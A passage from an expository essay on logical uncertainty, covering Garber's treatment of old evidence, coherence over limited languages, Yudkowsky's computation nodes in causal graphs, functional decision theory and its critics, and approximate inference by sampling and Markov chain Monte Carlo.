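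They also discuss Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who keeps some information from the statistician. If the statistician knows only that the assistant has looked up a digit somewhere, a credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7 is coherent. But the statistician does know where the digit comes from, and ignoring that violates the principle of total evidence, by which a reasoner should take account of everything it knows. It can also waste useful knowledge, since a statistician who forgets that the digit belongs to a sum of primes can no longer notice that the sum is odd.

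### Garber's hand-held calculator

The best-developed Bayesian reply keeps the axioms and changes the list of possible worlds. Garber contrasted two things a Bayesian might be trying to build. One is a scientific robot with a single language that can express every hypothesis, every observation and all of mathematics. Its possible worlds are the logically possible ones, so it has to be logically omniscient. The other is a hand-held calculator into which a scientist enters only the sentences that matter to the problem.

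Suppose those sentences are a hypothesis h, some evidence e, and the statement "h entails e". Garber enters all three as atomic sentences, so the calculator treats each as an unanalysed unit that can be true or false. The eight combinations of true and false are the possible worlds for the problem, and "h entails e" is false in four of them. A credence of less than 1 in "h entails e" therefore doesn't expose the scientist to a loss in every world, even if h does entail e.

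So far nothing connects "h entails e" with entailment. Garber adds a condition, which he calls (K\*):

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B")

In other words, the scientist gives no credence to a world in which A is true, A entails B, and B is false. So if the scientist learns that A entails B and that B is false, A's probability drops to 0, as it should. The same happens if A turns out to entail two contradictory claims. Garber proved that the axioms and (K\*) still allow almost every statement of the form "A entails B" to have a credence strictly between 0 and 1.

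The problem of old evidence now has a solution. The middle column below shows the numbers from one of his examples, in which the scientist is already certain of e.

| | Garber's numbers | Another permitted choice |
|---|---|---|
| h true, and h entails e | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| h true, and h does not entail e | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| h false, and h entails e | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| h false, and h does not entail e | 0.5 | 0.26 |
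| Credence in h at the start | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Credence in h after learning that h entails e | 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 | 0.06/0.4 = 0.15 |

With Garber's numbers, discovering the entailment raises the credence in h from 0.4 to 0.75 by ordinary conditioning. The numbers in the right-hand column also satisfy the axioms and (K\*), but a scientist who held them would become less confident in a theory on finding that it explained a known fact. Garber proved that the credence can rise, but whether it does depends on the starting credences, which his conditions hardly restrict. He acknowledged that someone would have to check the historical cases to see whether the scientists had started with credences that would produce a rise. His "intuition" was that they had.

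Garber's own proof shows another weakness of (K\*). To show that entailment statements can have intermediate credences, he constructs a probability function that, for most sentences A, treats "A entails B" as if it meant "A is false". This function satisfies (K\*) trivially, because A and "A entails B" are then never true together. Garber conceded that (K\*) doesn't guarantee that the entailment symbol stands for any kind of implication.

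Later philosophers tried to extend the method to theories that make old evidence likely without entailing it. According to *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* (2017), these extensions are either unsound or poorly motivated, depending on the kind of explanation involved. This matters for causal models because most of them have error terms, so they make their observations probable rather than certain.

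### The engineer's dial, one setting at a time

The approach looks much stronger on a problem with a simple logical structure. Suppose the engineer's dial has only four equally likely settings, and each setting has its own atomic sentence, "this setting sends the ball left". The engineer hasn't traced any of the paths, so gives each sentence a credence of 0.6 and treats the sentences as independent of one another and of the dial. The ball comes out on the left.

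At first the engineer learns nothing about the dial, because all four settings explain what happened equally well. But the engineer's credence that setting 1 sends the ball left goes up. The dial has a 0.25 probability of being at 1, in which case the engineer has just seen that setting send the ball left. Otherwise the credence stays at 0.6. The new credence is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, so watching a ball has provided evidence about a matter of logic.

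The engineer now traces the settings in order. Suppose that 1, 3 and 4 lead left and that 2 leads right.

| Traced so far | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 (left) | 0.357 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 1 (left), 2 (right) | 0.455 | 0 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 1 (left), 2 (right), 3 (left) | 0.385 | 0 | 0.385 | 0.231 |
| All four | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

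Each row follows from the one above by Bayes' rule, and the last row is the true posterior. An engineer who runs out of time halfway has reasonable credences to act on.

Much of this success comes from assuming that the four sentences are independent. In a real machine, neighbouring settings would send the ball past many of the same levers, so the result for one would be evidence about the others. With a million settings, the engineer would have to spread credence over 2^1,000,000 combinations of left and right, and would need the kind of shortcut that exists only for some graphs. Cooper's theorem also applies to this new inference. The engineer may be unable to finish calculating what to believe about the unfinished calculation, and adding another layer of atomic sentences would raise the same question.

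### What coherence over a limited set guarantees

Garber's scientist is still omniscient about a small part of logic. Coherence requires credence 1 in every tautology of the local language, meaning every combination of its atomic sentences that is true whatever their truth values. The satisfiability puzzles show how demanding this is. If the letters of a 100-letter formula are atomic sentences in the local language, then giving the formula credence 1 is coherent exactly when some assignment makes it true, so checking one's own coherence is as hard as solving the puzzle.

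The scientist can avoid this only by entering the whole formula as a single unanalysed sentence. Garber noticed that his conditions, oddly, require certainty in "if A then B" whenever it is a tautology but permit doubt about whether A entails B. He offered an extra rule to remove the doubt, and remarked that adding it would sacrifice little, since scientists usually care about entailments in a richer logic. This is plausible for Einstein, but it doesn't help an engineer whose machine has levers that each move left or right, because truth-functional logic can describe that machine completely.

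Haim Gaifman took the limitation further in a 2004 paper, *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*. He proposed that a reasoner assign credences over a limited set of sentences and keep them coherent only with respect to the logical relations within that set. A bounded reasoner can meet this standard if the set is small enough.

The standard places little constraint on what lies outside the engineer's set of statements. Let A be "the ball passes lever 900" and B be "the ball comes out on the left". The engineer has credence 0.5 in A and 0.4 in B. Suppose that A implies B through ten small steps, but the intermediate statements are not in the set. The credences are then coherent. If the engineer adds the intermediate statements, each of which obviously follows from the one before, credence cannot fall along the chain from A to B, so 0.5 in A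 and 0.4 in B are no longer coherent. At least one of them has to change, but coherence doesn't determine which. Gaifman accepted that credences shift as the context changes. The drawback is that the choice of context then partly settles what one might have expected evidence and argument to settle.

A related idea in recent philosophy is that a person's beliefs come in fragments, which guide the person on different occasions and need not be consistent with each other. Fleisher (2021), in *Fragmentation and Old Evidence*, uses this idea to answer Glymour. An astronomer could be certain of Mercury's motion in one fragment without using that certainty when first assessing a new theory of gravity. This seems closer to how people think than a single coherent set of credences. But each fragment still needs some limit on the logic it contains, or the omniscience problem reappears inside it.

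### Who could win the bets?

The usual argument for the axioms is the Dutch book argument. Someone with credence p in a claim should be willing to pay anything less than $10p for a ticket worth $10 if the claim is true. According to the argument, credences are irrational if they commit a person to a series of bets that loses money in every possible world. A credence below 1 in a logical truth always fails this test, but it can fail for quite different reasons, as three cases show.

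An engineer with credence 0.6 in "left" and also 0.6 in "right" will pay $5.90 for a $10 ticket on each. Only one ticket pays out, so the engineer spends $11.80 and gets back $10. The seller makes $1.80 without knowing anything about the machine. Coherence over a set containing just those two sentences prevents this clear failure.

Next, take the engineer with credence 0.5 in A and 0.4 in B. A bettor who knows that A implies B sells the engineer a ticket on A for $4.90 and buys one on B from the engineer for $4.10, which leaves the engineer $0.80 down. If A is true, so is B, and the two payouts cancel. If both are false, neither ticket pays out. If only B is true, the engineer owes another $10. The engineer therefore loses at least $0.80 whatever happens. The bettor needs to have found the ten-step proof that the engineer missed, but doesn't need to know where the ball goes.

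In the third case the engineer has credence 0.6 in "left" and 0.4 in "right", but the design sends the ball right. A ticket on "left" at $5.90 loses in every world that fits the blueprints, so this is technically a sure loss. But the bettor must have traced the path to sell the ticket with confidence. The outsider, who hasn't seen the blueprints and also has a credence of 0.6 in "left", would lose the same $5.90 to the same bettor, and nobody would call the outsider irrational, because the bettor knew more.

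The Dutch book argument therefore seems strong in the first case and very weak in the third. The second case is in between, and how bad it looks depends on how hard the proof was to find. This suggests a standard that takes the bettor's computing power into account. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) combines probability with the theory of algorithms to model fair bets on unproved mathematical statements along these lines, and considers markets in which traders have limited computing resources. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a weaker betting standard of this sort to define a reasoner that assigns probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic.

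### Conditioning only on what one has worked out

A simpler reply is that a reasoner could leave logic out of the possible worlds, start with some credences, and condition on each mathematical fact once it has been proved. Nobody would then have to assign probabilities to sentences about entailment.

However, conditioning on a fact changes nothing unless the reasoner previously gave that fact a credence below 1. If the reasoner's credences obey the standard axioms, every mathematical fact already has credence 1, so proving it makes no difference. If they violate the axioms, the reasoner needs another account of what the credences were before the proof, which leads back to Garber's atomic sentences or something like them.

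One could instead handle logical discoveries without conditioning. On learning that h entails e, the reasoner sets P(e | h) to 1, then adjusts the other credences until they are all coherent again, or as coherent as the reasoner can make them. Garber considered this proposal, which Good called evolving probability, and rejected it for three reasons.

Garber gives three reasons against a rule that only tells a reasoner who discovers an entailment to make their credences consistent with it. First, the rule doesn't settle what to believe. Suppose the credence in h is 0.4 and the credence in "h and e" is 0.3. Once the reasoner knows that h entails e, the two must be equal, but both could become 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, so the same discovery may lower the credence in h, leave it alone or raise it. Second, the reasoner still needs separate rules for learning from observations and from proofs. The third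 reason seems decisive for old evidence. If e is already certain, P(e | h) is already 1, so the rule recommends no change, and Einstein's discovery that general relativity accounts for Mercury's known orbit would not have changed his confidence in the theory.

### Where do the first credences come from?

Every version of the extended theory needs starting credences for logical claims, and frequencies are the natural source. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the example of guessing whether a large number N is prime. Roughly 1/ln N of the numbers near N are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, so the starting credence for a number of about 100 digits would be about 1/230, or 0.0043.

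A quick look can improve on this. An odd last digit rules out half of the numbers but none of the large primes, so the credence doubles to 0.0087. Checking that 3, 5 and 7 don't divide the number multiplies the credence by 3/2, 5/4 and 7/6, which brings it to about 0.019. Each credence is the frequency of primes among numbers that have passed the same tests, and it is hard to see how someone who has done only that much work could make a better guess.

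But any particular number belongs to many groups, which can give different frequencies. It may be one less than a power of 2, or someone may have posted it online as a challenge to factor. The reasoner has to choose the relevant group without guidance from the axioms. For a conjecture unlike any that mathematicians have settled, there may be no useful group at all. MacFie reaches a similar view about "semi-rigorous proofs", Doron Zeilberger's idea that mathematicians might sometimes publish a statement as very probably true without paying for the computation that would make it certain. MacFie comments that the probabilities attached to such results would be inherently subjective.

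Bayesians have long accepted subjective starting credences about the world, on the grounds that enough shared evidence brings people's credences closer together. This defence may not work for credences about mathematics. Two mathematicians who disagree about a conjecture will agree once they have a proof, but by then neither needs a probability. They want to agree beforehand, and neither Garber's conditions nor coherence over a limited set ensures that their credences will move closer together as they work.

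### Worlds in which arithmetic fails

All of these replies give some credence to logical falsehoods, so they all need possible worlds in which those falsehoods are true. Hacking justified this most clearly. A world is personally possible for someone if they have not yet ruled it out by observation, reasoning or any other means. Hacking argued that a choice shows irrationality only if a better alternative exists in every world that is personally possible for the person choosing. An onlooker who has finished the calculation may see a better alternative, but that alone doesn't show that the choice was irrational.

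Philosophers have since extended this to the main rival of the Dutch book argument, which judges credences by their accuracy instead of by the money they could lose. On that argument, credences are irrational if some other set would be closer to the truth in every possible world. If only logically possible worlds count, a credence of 0.6 in a theorem is irrational, because 0.7 is closer to the truth in all of them. If a world in which the theorem is false also counts, 0.7 is further from the truth than 0.6 in that world, so the objection no longer applies.

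Learning then works the same way for observations and proofs, since both eliminate worlds, so a result about the value of evidence can help us judge when ignorance of logic is a fault. Good proved in 1967 that someone who can get evidence for free, and will use it sensibly, never expects to do worse by getting it. If calculation is also free, the same reasoning favours calculating everything, so logical omniscience remains a standard for an ideal agent. For anyone else, whether to calculate depends on the cost. If correctly naming a digit of pi wins $10, a guess is worth $1 on average, so computing the digit makes sense only if it costs less than $9. If it costs more, Savage's bettor can decline to compute without being irrational.

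Deciding which impossible worlds to admit is harder. If any assignment of true and false to any sentences makes a world, then no credences between 0 and 1 are ever irrational. A world in which the ball goes both left and right would count, so the engineer who paid $11.80 for two tickets would not be irrational. The obvious restriction, to admit only worlds where simple inferences hold, such as the step from "A and B" to A, excludes too much. Long proofs consist of simple steps, so a world where every simple step holds contains no falsehood that a proof could refute. The engineer is then omniscient again, at least about everything that has a proof.

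Suppose the ball passes 10,000 levers and comes out on the left. In any world where the same design sends it right, the ball must deviate from the blueprint at one or more levers. If the engineer looked at such a lever, they would see the error and rule out that world immediately. So the engineer's entire credence of 0.4 in "right" belongs to worlds that contain an obvious error, and the engineer still considers those worlds possible only because they haven't checked the levers where the errors occur.

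One could accept this and keep every world in which no contradiction turns up within, say, 1,000 steps of reasoning. A bounded reasoner can at least understand such a rule. However, it makes rationality depend on how one counts steps and where one sets the limit. If the shortest refutation of "right" takes 1,001 steps, an engineer who gives it a credence of 0.4 is rational under this limit but irrational under a limit of 1,001.

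## What goes wrong in a causal graph when the unknown is the result of a calculation?

A bounded reasoner will hold credences between 0 and 1 about the results of calculations it has not finished, whichever theory of those credences turns out to be right. It will also want to combine them with its causal models, for instance to predict what a machine is about to do. Yudkowsky used an example with two calculators to show that putting an unfinished multiplication into an ordinary causal graph can lead a reasoner to pay $25 for a ticket that is almost certainly worthless.

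### Two calculators and one multiplication

Yudkowsky sketched the argument in a 2009 blog post, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, and worked it out in the 2010 paper. One calculator is in Mongolia and another is on Neptune. Each will multiply 678 by 987 and show the answer at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, which leaves no time for a signal to pass between them. Before then the reasoner visits both, inspects them transistor by transistor, and confirms that each will carry out this multiplication correctly. A trustworthy source adds that the answer is either 669186 or 669168. The reasoner doesn't work it out, and so has a credence of 0.5 in each number. (The last digits would settle the matter, because 8 × 7 = 56 and the product must therefore end in 6. The example requires a reasoner who has not done even that much.)

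The same factory in Taiwan made both calculators, so the obvious causal graph is

screen M ← state M ← factory → state N → screen N

where M stands for Mongolia, N for Neptune, and "state" for the complete physical condition of a calculator. The trouble follows in four steps:

1. The inspection has told the reasoner both states.
2. By the Markov condition, the states screen off the two screens from each other, so P(screen M, screen N | state M, state N) = P(screen M | state M) × P(screen N | state N).
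3. Given the states, the reasoner has a credence of 0.5 that the Mongolian screen will show 669186, and the same for the screen on Neptune.
4. The credence that both will show 669186 must therefore be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

But the reasoner knows that both calculators work and do the same multiplication. If one shows 669186, the other will too, and the credence that both will show it should be 0.5.

| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Credence by the graph | Sensible credence |
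|---|---|---|---|
| 669186 | 669186 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 669186 | 669168 | 0.25 | almost 0 |
| 669168 | 669186 | 0.25 | almost 0 |
| 669168 | 669168 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Suppose someone offers a ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669186 and Neptune shows 669168. According to the graph, the ticket is worth $25. Yudkowsky says a sensible person would not pay ten cents for it. The graph also leads the reasoner to turn down a guaranteed profit. A $2 ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669186 or Neptune shows 669168 is sure to win, because one of those numbers is the product and both screens will show it. But the graph gives it a 0.75 probability of winning, so the reasoner values it at only about $1.58.

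These mistakes are worse than not knowing the product. To profit from the reasoner's credence of 0.5 in 669186, a bettor would have to do the multiplication, but anyone who knows that the two calculators are doing the same multiplication can profit from selling the $100 ticket without knowing the answer. The engineer made the same kind of mistake by paying $11.80 for two tickets when only one could win.

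### Why a shared history does not help

Two calculators can agree without sharing a maker. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, gives an example in which Mayan engineers build a multiplying device out of cords and pegs, while cartographers in Song-dynasty China automate the abacus. Both groups multiply 758439 by 990452. If the third digit of the Chinese answer is odd, a causal graph with no path between the two devices gives a probability of 0.5 that the third digit of the Mayan answer is even. The right probability is effectively zero.

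Altair then adds a common physical cause c, in case the graph has left out some ancient contact. If s₁ and s₂ are the states of the devices and o₁ and o₂ are their outputs, then

P(o₁, o₂, s₁, s₂) = Σ P(o₁ | s₁) P(o₂ | s₂) P(s₁ | c) P(s₂ | c) P(c)

where the sum runs over the values of c. The first two factors do not contain c, so they come outside the sum, and what remains inside adds up to P(s₁, s₂). Dividing both sides by P(s₁, s₂) gives

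P(o₁, o₂ | s₁, s₂) = P(o₁ | s₁) × P(o₂ | s₂)

The outputs are independent again, because a shared history can affect them only through the states, which the reasoner has already seen. So adding more detail about the past will not make this graph give the right answer.

This difficulty doesn't arise with dice. In Yudkowsky's envelope example, the two sums are no longer correlated once the reasoner opens the envelopes and examines the helpers' dice. The reasoner may still be unable to predict how the Mongolian die will fall, but learning the result on Neptune won't help. With the calculators, the reasoner can still learn what the Mongolian screen will show from the result on Neptune, even after examining everything there is to examine.

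### Adding a computation node

Yudkowsky's remedy resembles the one for the envelopes, where adding the shared number to the graph made the independences come out right. The shared number is now the product of 678 and 987. A computation node is a variable that stands for the unknown result of a known calculation. With one added, the equations are

factory = f₁(u₁)

state M = f₂(factory)

state N = f₃(factory)

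product = f₄(u₄)

screen M = f₅(product, state M)

screen N = f₆(product, state N)

The error terms u₁ and u₄ are independent. The term u₄ represents the reasoner's ignorance of arithmetic, and sets the product to either 669186 or 669168, each with probability 0.5. A calculator in a sound state shows the product on its screen.

The reasoner finds the credence that both screens will show 669186 by averaging over the two possible products. If the product is 669186, both screens show it with probability 1, and if it is 669168, neither does. This gives 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 0.5, which is correct. The probability that the $100 ticket pays out is 0.5 × 1 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 × 1 = 0, so the ticket is worth nothing.

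The graph's other independences are also correct. The product has no arrow to or from the factory or the states, so the reasoner learns nothing about the answer by taking a calculator apart unless they also follow the calculation through. Once the reasoner knows the product, each screen stops being evidence about the other. If there is a small chance that stray radiation will corrupt a display, an error in Mongolia does not make one on Neptune any more likely. The product and the state of a calculator both have arrows to the screen, so they behave like rain and the sprinkler. If someone who had not inspected the Mongolian calculator saw it show 669168 and then learned that the product was 669186, they would conclude that the calculator was faulty.

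Nobody can observe the product directly. A person learns it from a pocket calculator, marks on paper, or a process in their own brain, and Yudkowsky would treat each of these as another physical variable with an arrow from the product. Observing any of them changes the person's beliefs about the product, and therefore their predictions for both screens. Mental arithmetic can thus be modeled as one more display, with its own chance of error.

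For Yudkowsky, an arrow from a number to a screen in Mongolia means only that uncertainty about a calculation follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as uncertainty about a cause. He denies that it means numbers physically move electrons.

### Three calculators that disagree

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* also describes three slightly unreliable calculators computing 123 × 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. The post treats each display as evidence about the result. For example, suppose the two answers are equally likely at the start and each calculator has an independent 1% chance of showing the wrong one.

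If the answer is 56,088, two calculators were right and one was wrong, which has probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.009801. If the answer is 56,086, two were wrong and one was right, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099. By Bayes' rule,

P(56,088 | displays) = 0.009801 / (0.009801 + 0.000099) = 0.99

The credence changes with each display as follows.

| Displays seen so far | Credence in 56,088 |
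|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| 56,088 | 0.99 |
| 56,088 and 56,088 | 0.9999 |
| 56,088, 56,088 and 56,086 | 0.99 |

The third display cancels one of the first two, so the reasoner is as confident as after a single reading. The credence that a fourth calculator will show 56,088 is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802. In a graph without a computation node, inspecting the calculators makes the displays independent, so the prediction for the fourth stays at 0.5 no matter how many displays the reasoner has seen.

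Physical common causes still matter. Suppose the two calculators that agree share a chip, so they are either both right or both wrong. Then the displays have probability 0.99 × 0.01 if the answer is 56,088 and 0.01 × 0.99 if it is 56,086. These are equal, so the credence in 56,088 falls to 0.5. Together, the two calculators now provide only as much evidence as the third, which contradicts them. A graph of this case needs a node for the chip to account for shared errors and a node for the product to account for agreement between calculators that work.

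The result also depends on starting at even odds. If the reasoner had begun with a credence of 0.01 in 56,088, the same three displays would have raised it only to 0.5. Someone who noticed that 3 × 6 = 18 would know that the answer ends in 8, and could rule out 56,086 without looking at any display. So the right starting credence depends on how much of the calculation the reasoner has already done. The graph has a node for this credence, but its value has to come from some other method. Yudkowsky leaves that method open and suggests that "ask a human mathematician" will do for now. Altair finds 0.5 obvious for whether a digit is odd, but lists how to form such credences in general as an open problem.

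### Was the original graph really wrong?

A logically omniscient reasoner would not have this problem. After inspecting both calculators, it would be certain that each will show 669186, so its credence that both will is 1 × 1 = 1. Certain outcomes are trivially independent, so the Markov condition holds. The original graph also describes the machines accurately, since the calculator in Mongolia does not affect the one on Neptune.

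Yudkowsky accepts this, and presents computation nodes as a way of managing a lack of logical omniscience. The mistake arises when the reasoner tries to use a credence of 0.5. The original graph can't represent that credence, because the state of a sound calculator completely determines what its screen will show. To include it, the modeller has to treat each screen as if it had its own error term, like a separate coin toss. But the two screens depend on the same unknown number, as the two sums did in the envelope example.

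A computation node therefore describes the reasoner's knowledge, not the machines. A colleague who has done the multiplication can leave it out, so two people looking at the same calculators may need different graphs. An ordinary hidden variable is different, because something like the engineer's dial is part of the machine whether or not anyone knows its setting. Someone who wants causal graphs to describe only physical systems could keep the original graph and record credences about arithmetic elsewhere. But they would then need a separate rule for combining the two, whereas adding the node combines them with little extra work.

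A statistician might object that the product is a fixed number, so it makes no sense to give it a probability. Yudkowsky replies that a die roll which someone has already written down and sealed in an envelope is fixed too. He also offers a grim choice between two gambles. In one, a person is shot if the product is 669186. In the other, the person is shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, so the chance of dying is 15/16. Anyone who has not done the multiplication should prefer the first gamble, which suggests that their uncertainty about the product works like a probability well below 15/16. (The product is in fact 669186, so the sensible choice would be fatal.)

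### Which processes share a node?

The two calculators clearly belong under the same computation node because, in the story, both multiply correctly. Real calculators can make errors. Altair points out that one calculator might have a faulty carry mechanism, and then the two outputs can differ.

Such a machine can still be informative. To multiply 678 by 987, a calculator might add the three partial products 4,746, 54,240 and 610,200. If it fails to carry in this addition, it shows 668186, which is 1,000 too low. Its last digit is still right, because no carry enters the last column. A reasoner who understands the fault and sees a 6 at the end can rule out 669168 and predict what a sound calculator will show.

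So the broken machine neither shows the product nor is independent of it. A modeller could represent this by giving each partial product its own node, with arrows to both screens, but they would then need to know how each machine works inside. The more finely they divide the calculation, the more of it they have to write down, and a reasoner who knew the values of these new nodes would only have to add them to get the answer.

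Machines with very different designs can also share a result. One calculator might multiply in columns while another adds 987 to itself 678 times. Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm, such as multiplication, from a computation, which is an algorithm with every input fixed and so always has the same result. This distinction prevents multiplications of different numbers from being treated as the same, but it doesn't explain how to recognise two machines that do the same thing, which can be hard even with complete blueprints. For example, to check that two circuits with the same hundred input switches always agree, one can connect their outputs to a gate that is true when they differ, then solve another satisfiability puzzle to find whether any setting of the switches makes the gate true.

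According to Altair, a general method would go through the graph, group the variables that result from the same calculation, and give each group a computation node as a parent. Altair concedes that nobody yet has an algorithm for deciding where to put these nodes or what conditional probabilities to attach to them.

A reasoner who is unsure whether two machines are doing the same multiplication can include that uncertainty in the graph as a further variable. Suppose the reasoner has a credence of 0.9 that the multiplications are the same, and otherwise treats the results as unrelated, with two equally likely values each. The credence that the screens will agree is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Difficulties over where to place the calculation's node are therefore a reason for caution about a particular graph, but they don't justify returning to a graph in which agreement between two reliable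 calculators is a coincidence.

Altair also asks where logical uncertainty ends. If the universe is deterministic, all uncertainty about the future of a fully described system is uncertainty about what the laws of physics imply. If two identical machines throw identical dice under identical conditions, a reasoner who has inspected both but cannot calculate how the dice will land should still expect them to show the same number. These dice would need a shared computation node, just as the calculators do. Ordinary dice are different because no two throws start in quite the same way, so the result of one throw doesn't help predict another.

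### Arrows between calculations

Suppose a third calculator is computing 678 × 988. The result is 678 more than the earlier product, so it must be 669864 or 669846, and a reasoner who learns either product can find the other by adding or subtracting 678. The graph therefore needs to connect the two computation nodes. Should an arrow run from 678 × 987 to 678 × 988, should it run the other way, or should both nodes have a common parent?

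The choice of arrangement doesn't matter for predicting the screens. All three can represent the same credences, since P(A) × P(B | A) always equals P(B) × P(A | B). Any arrangement works as long as its arrows form no loops.

In a physical system, an experiment can settle which way an arrow points. Wetting the pavement with a bucket does not cause rain, so no arrow runs from wetness to rain. But nobody can change one product and watch what happens to the other. Logic does not supply a direction either, because "if A then B" is equivalent to "if not B then not A". *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* admits to "visible incompletenesses" on this point. It has no general method for drawing graphs with calculations that depend on other calculations, are correlated with them in some uncertain way, or reason about them without running them.

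A reasoner who knows some arithmetic can see connections between a great many calculations. If the modeller drew an arrow for every connection, the graph would have a high treewidth and inference in it could be intractable. The modeller therefore has to leave most of the arrows out, which risks treating connected calculations as independent.

### What if the product were different?

The direction of the arrows starts to matter when someone intervenes on a computation node. The modeller can easily replace the equation for the product with "product = 669168" and recalculate, and both screens then show 669168. But 678 × 987 is not 669168, so it is unclear what the altered graph describes.

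Yudkowsky developed computation nodes for a decision theory that relies on interventions of this kind. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out a later form of the theory, in which an agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function. The agent's graph has a node for that output, with arrows to its own action and to anything else that depends on the same function, such as a copy of the agent or an accurate prediction of what it will do. To compare its options, the agent sets the node to each possible output in turn and follows the arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked a general operator that takes any mathematical sentence and revises the agent's credences as if it were true, but they did not see how to define one. They instead assume that the agent already has a correct graph, and say that how to derive it from observation and experiment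 is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes more exactly what is missing. A causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. If two agents run the same source code, a physical intervention can change one agent's compiled program without changing the other's. A logical intervention would change how the code compiles everywhere, so it would affect both. MacDermott and colleagues say that people can often imagine the result of a logical intervention, but that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how to discover it by observation and experiment. They think this would take something like a formal theory of logical causality.

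The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the functional decision theory paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his report, he doubts that anyone has a good model of supposing a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians do it in proofs by contradiction, but there they accept whatever follows, including absurdities. If 678 × 987 were 669168, then 669168 would equal the true product, 669186. Subtracting gives 18 = 0, and dividing by 18 gives 1 = 0, so all numbers are equal. On this way of supposing, the screens would show 5 as well as 669168.

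To avoid this, the reasoner has to block most of the consequences. Schwarz points out that the revised credences would then be incoherent, since the reasoner presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic while supposing something that they rule out. It is also unclear what else should stay the same. If 678 × 987 were 669168, would 678 × 988 still be 669864, or would it also drop by 18? Schwarz raises the same problem about an agent's decisions. If the agent supposes that its decision function gives a different output in one situation, may it hold fixed the function's output in another? If not, the theory may recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation.

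Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. They add that an agent only needs to answer a narrow range of questions, such as how someone's prediction would change if the agent decided differently.

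The comparison with mathematicians works well for inference but is much less convincing for intervention. A reasoner who has not ruled out 669168 can ask what the screens will show if that is the product, which is all the two-calculator example requires. Mathematicians can likewise discuss what follows if the twin prime conjecture is false because, for all they know, it is. Once they had a proof, they would stop asking what else would be true if it were false, except perhaps to find another proof. But an intervention on the product is supposed to have a definite result even for someone who knows that the answer is 669186, and no one has said what it would do to the neighbouring product, 678 × 988.

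## Do approximate methods already deal with the difficulty?

A working statistician might doubt that examples about calculators on Neptune matter in practice, because statisticians fit models with thousands of hidden variables, rarely compute a posterior exactly, and treat the choice of approximation as engineering. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016), a review of one widely used approximation method, gives an example in which each of n measurements comes from one of K groups. The reasoner knows neither the groups' averages nor which measurement belongs to which group. Computing the exact posterior requires a sum over all Kⁿ ways of assigning measurements to groups, or about 10³⁰ terms for two groups and 100 measurements. Statisticians still fit such models on laptops because they accept an approximate answer.

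If approximation works this well, the engineer may not need a new theory of what to believe before a calculation is finished. That depends on what each method computes and on whether its user can tell how large the error is.

### Running the model forwards

The simplest method is to run the model forwards many times, throw away the runs that disagree with the observation, and count what happened in the rest. On the wet-pavement model, 1,000 runs leave about 580 with a wet pavement, and it rains in about 300 of those. The share of rainy runs estimates the posterior of 0.517, with a standard error of

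√(0.517 × 0.483 / 580) ≈ 0.02

So about two times in three, the estimate falls within 0.02 of the exact answer. Four times as many runs would halve the error.

The error depends on how many runs match the observation, not on how many hidden variables the model has. In the example with thirty possible causes of a wet pavement, 1,000 runs give about 455 wet cases, enough to estimate the posterior for any one cause, 0.044, with a standard error of about 0.01.

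The engineer can use the same method on the dial with a million settings. Tracing the ball for 1,000 random settings takes a thousandth of the work. If about 600 of them send it left, the share of those 600 in the lower half of the dial estimates the probability that the dial is in its lower half given that the ball went left, again to within about 0.02. For a broad question like this one, the working statistician is right.

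Factoring is different because the right answer can be too rare for sampling to find. If the announced product is 8051, one run in 210 draws the right pair of primes, so a thousand runs would give about five successes, all showing 83 and 97. But there are about 10⁵⁹⁴ pairs of 300-digit primes, so for a product of two such primes, a run would almost certainly never succeed. With no successful runs to count, the reasoner would have neither an estimate nor a standard error.

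Even the statistician's 0.02 depends on treating the computer's "random" numbers as if they were coin tosses. Computers usually produce these numbers with a deterministic program, so the 1,000 runs are one long calculation with a fixed result. A logically omniscient reasoner who knew the program and its starting value would know the estimate in advance, along with its exact error. Hennig, Osborne and Girolami (2015), in *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations*, point out that treating the outputs as random adds uncertainty to a procedure meant to reduce it. Ordinary sampling therefore already relies on credences about a calculation that nobody has done by other means.

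### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids throwing away most of the runs. A program starts in a state that fits the observation and then wanders from state to state, in such a way that the share of time it spends in each state approaches that state's posterior probability. In the version that Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published in 1953, each move has three steps:

1. Pick another state at random.
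2. Divide its probability by that of the current state.
3. Move there if the ratio is at least 1. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio.

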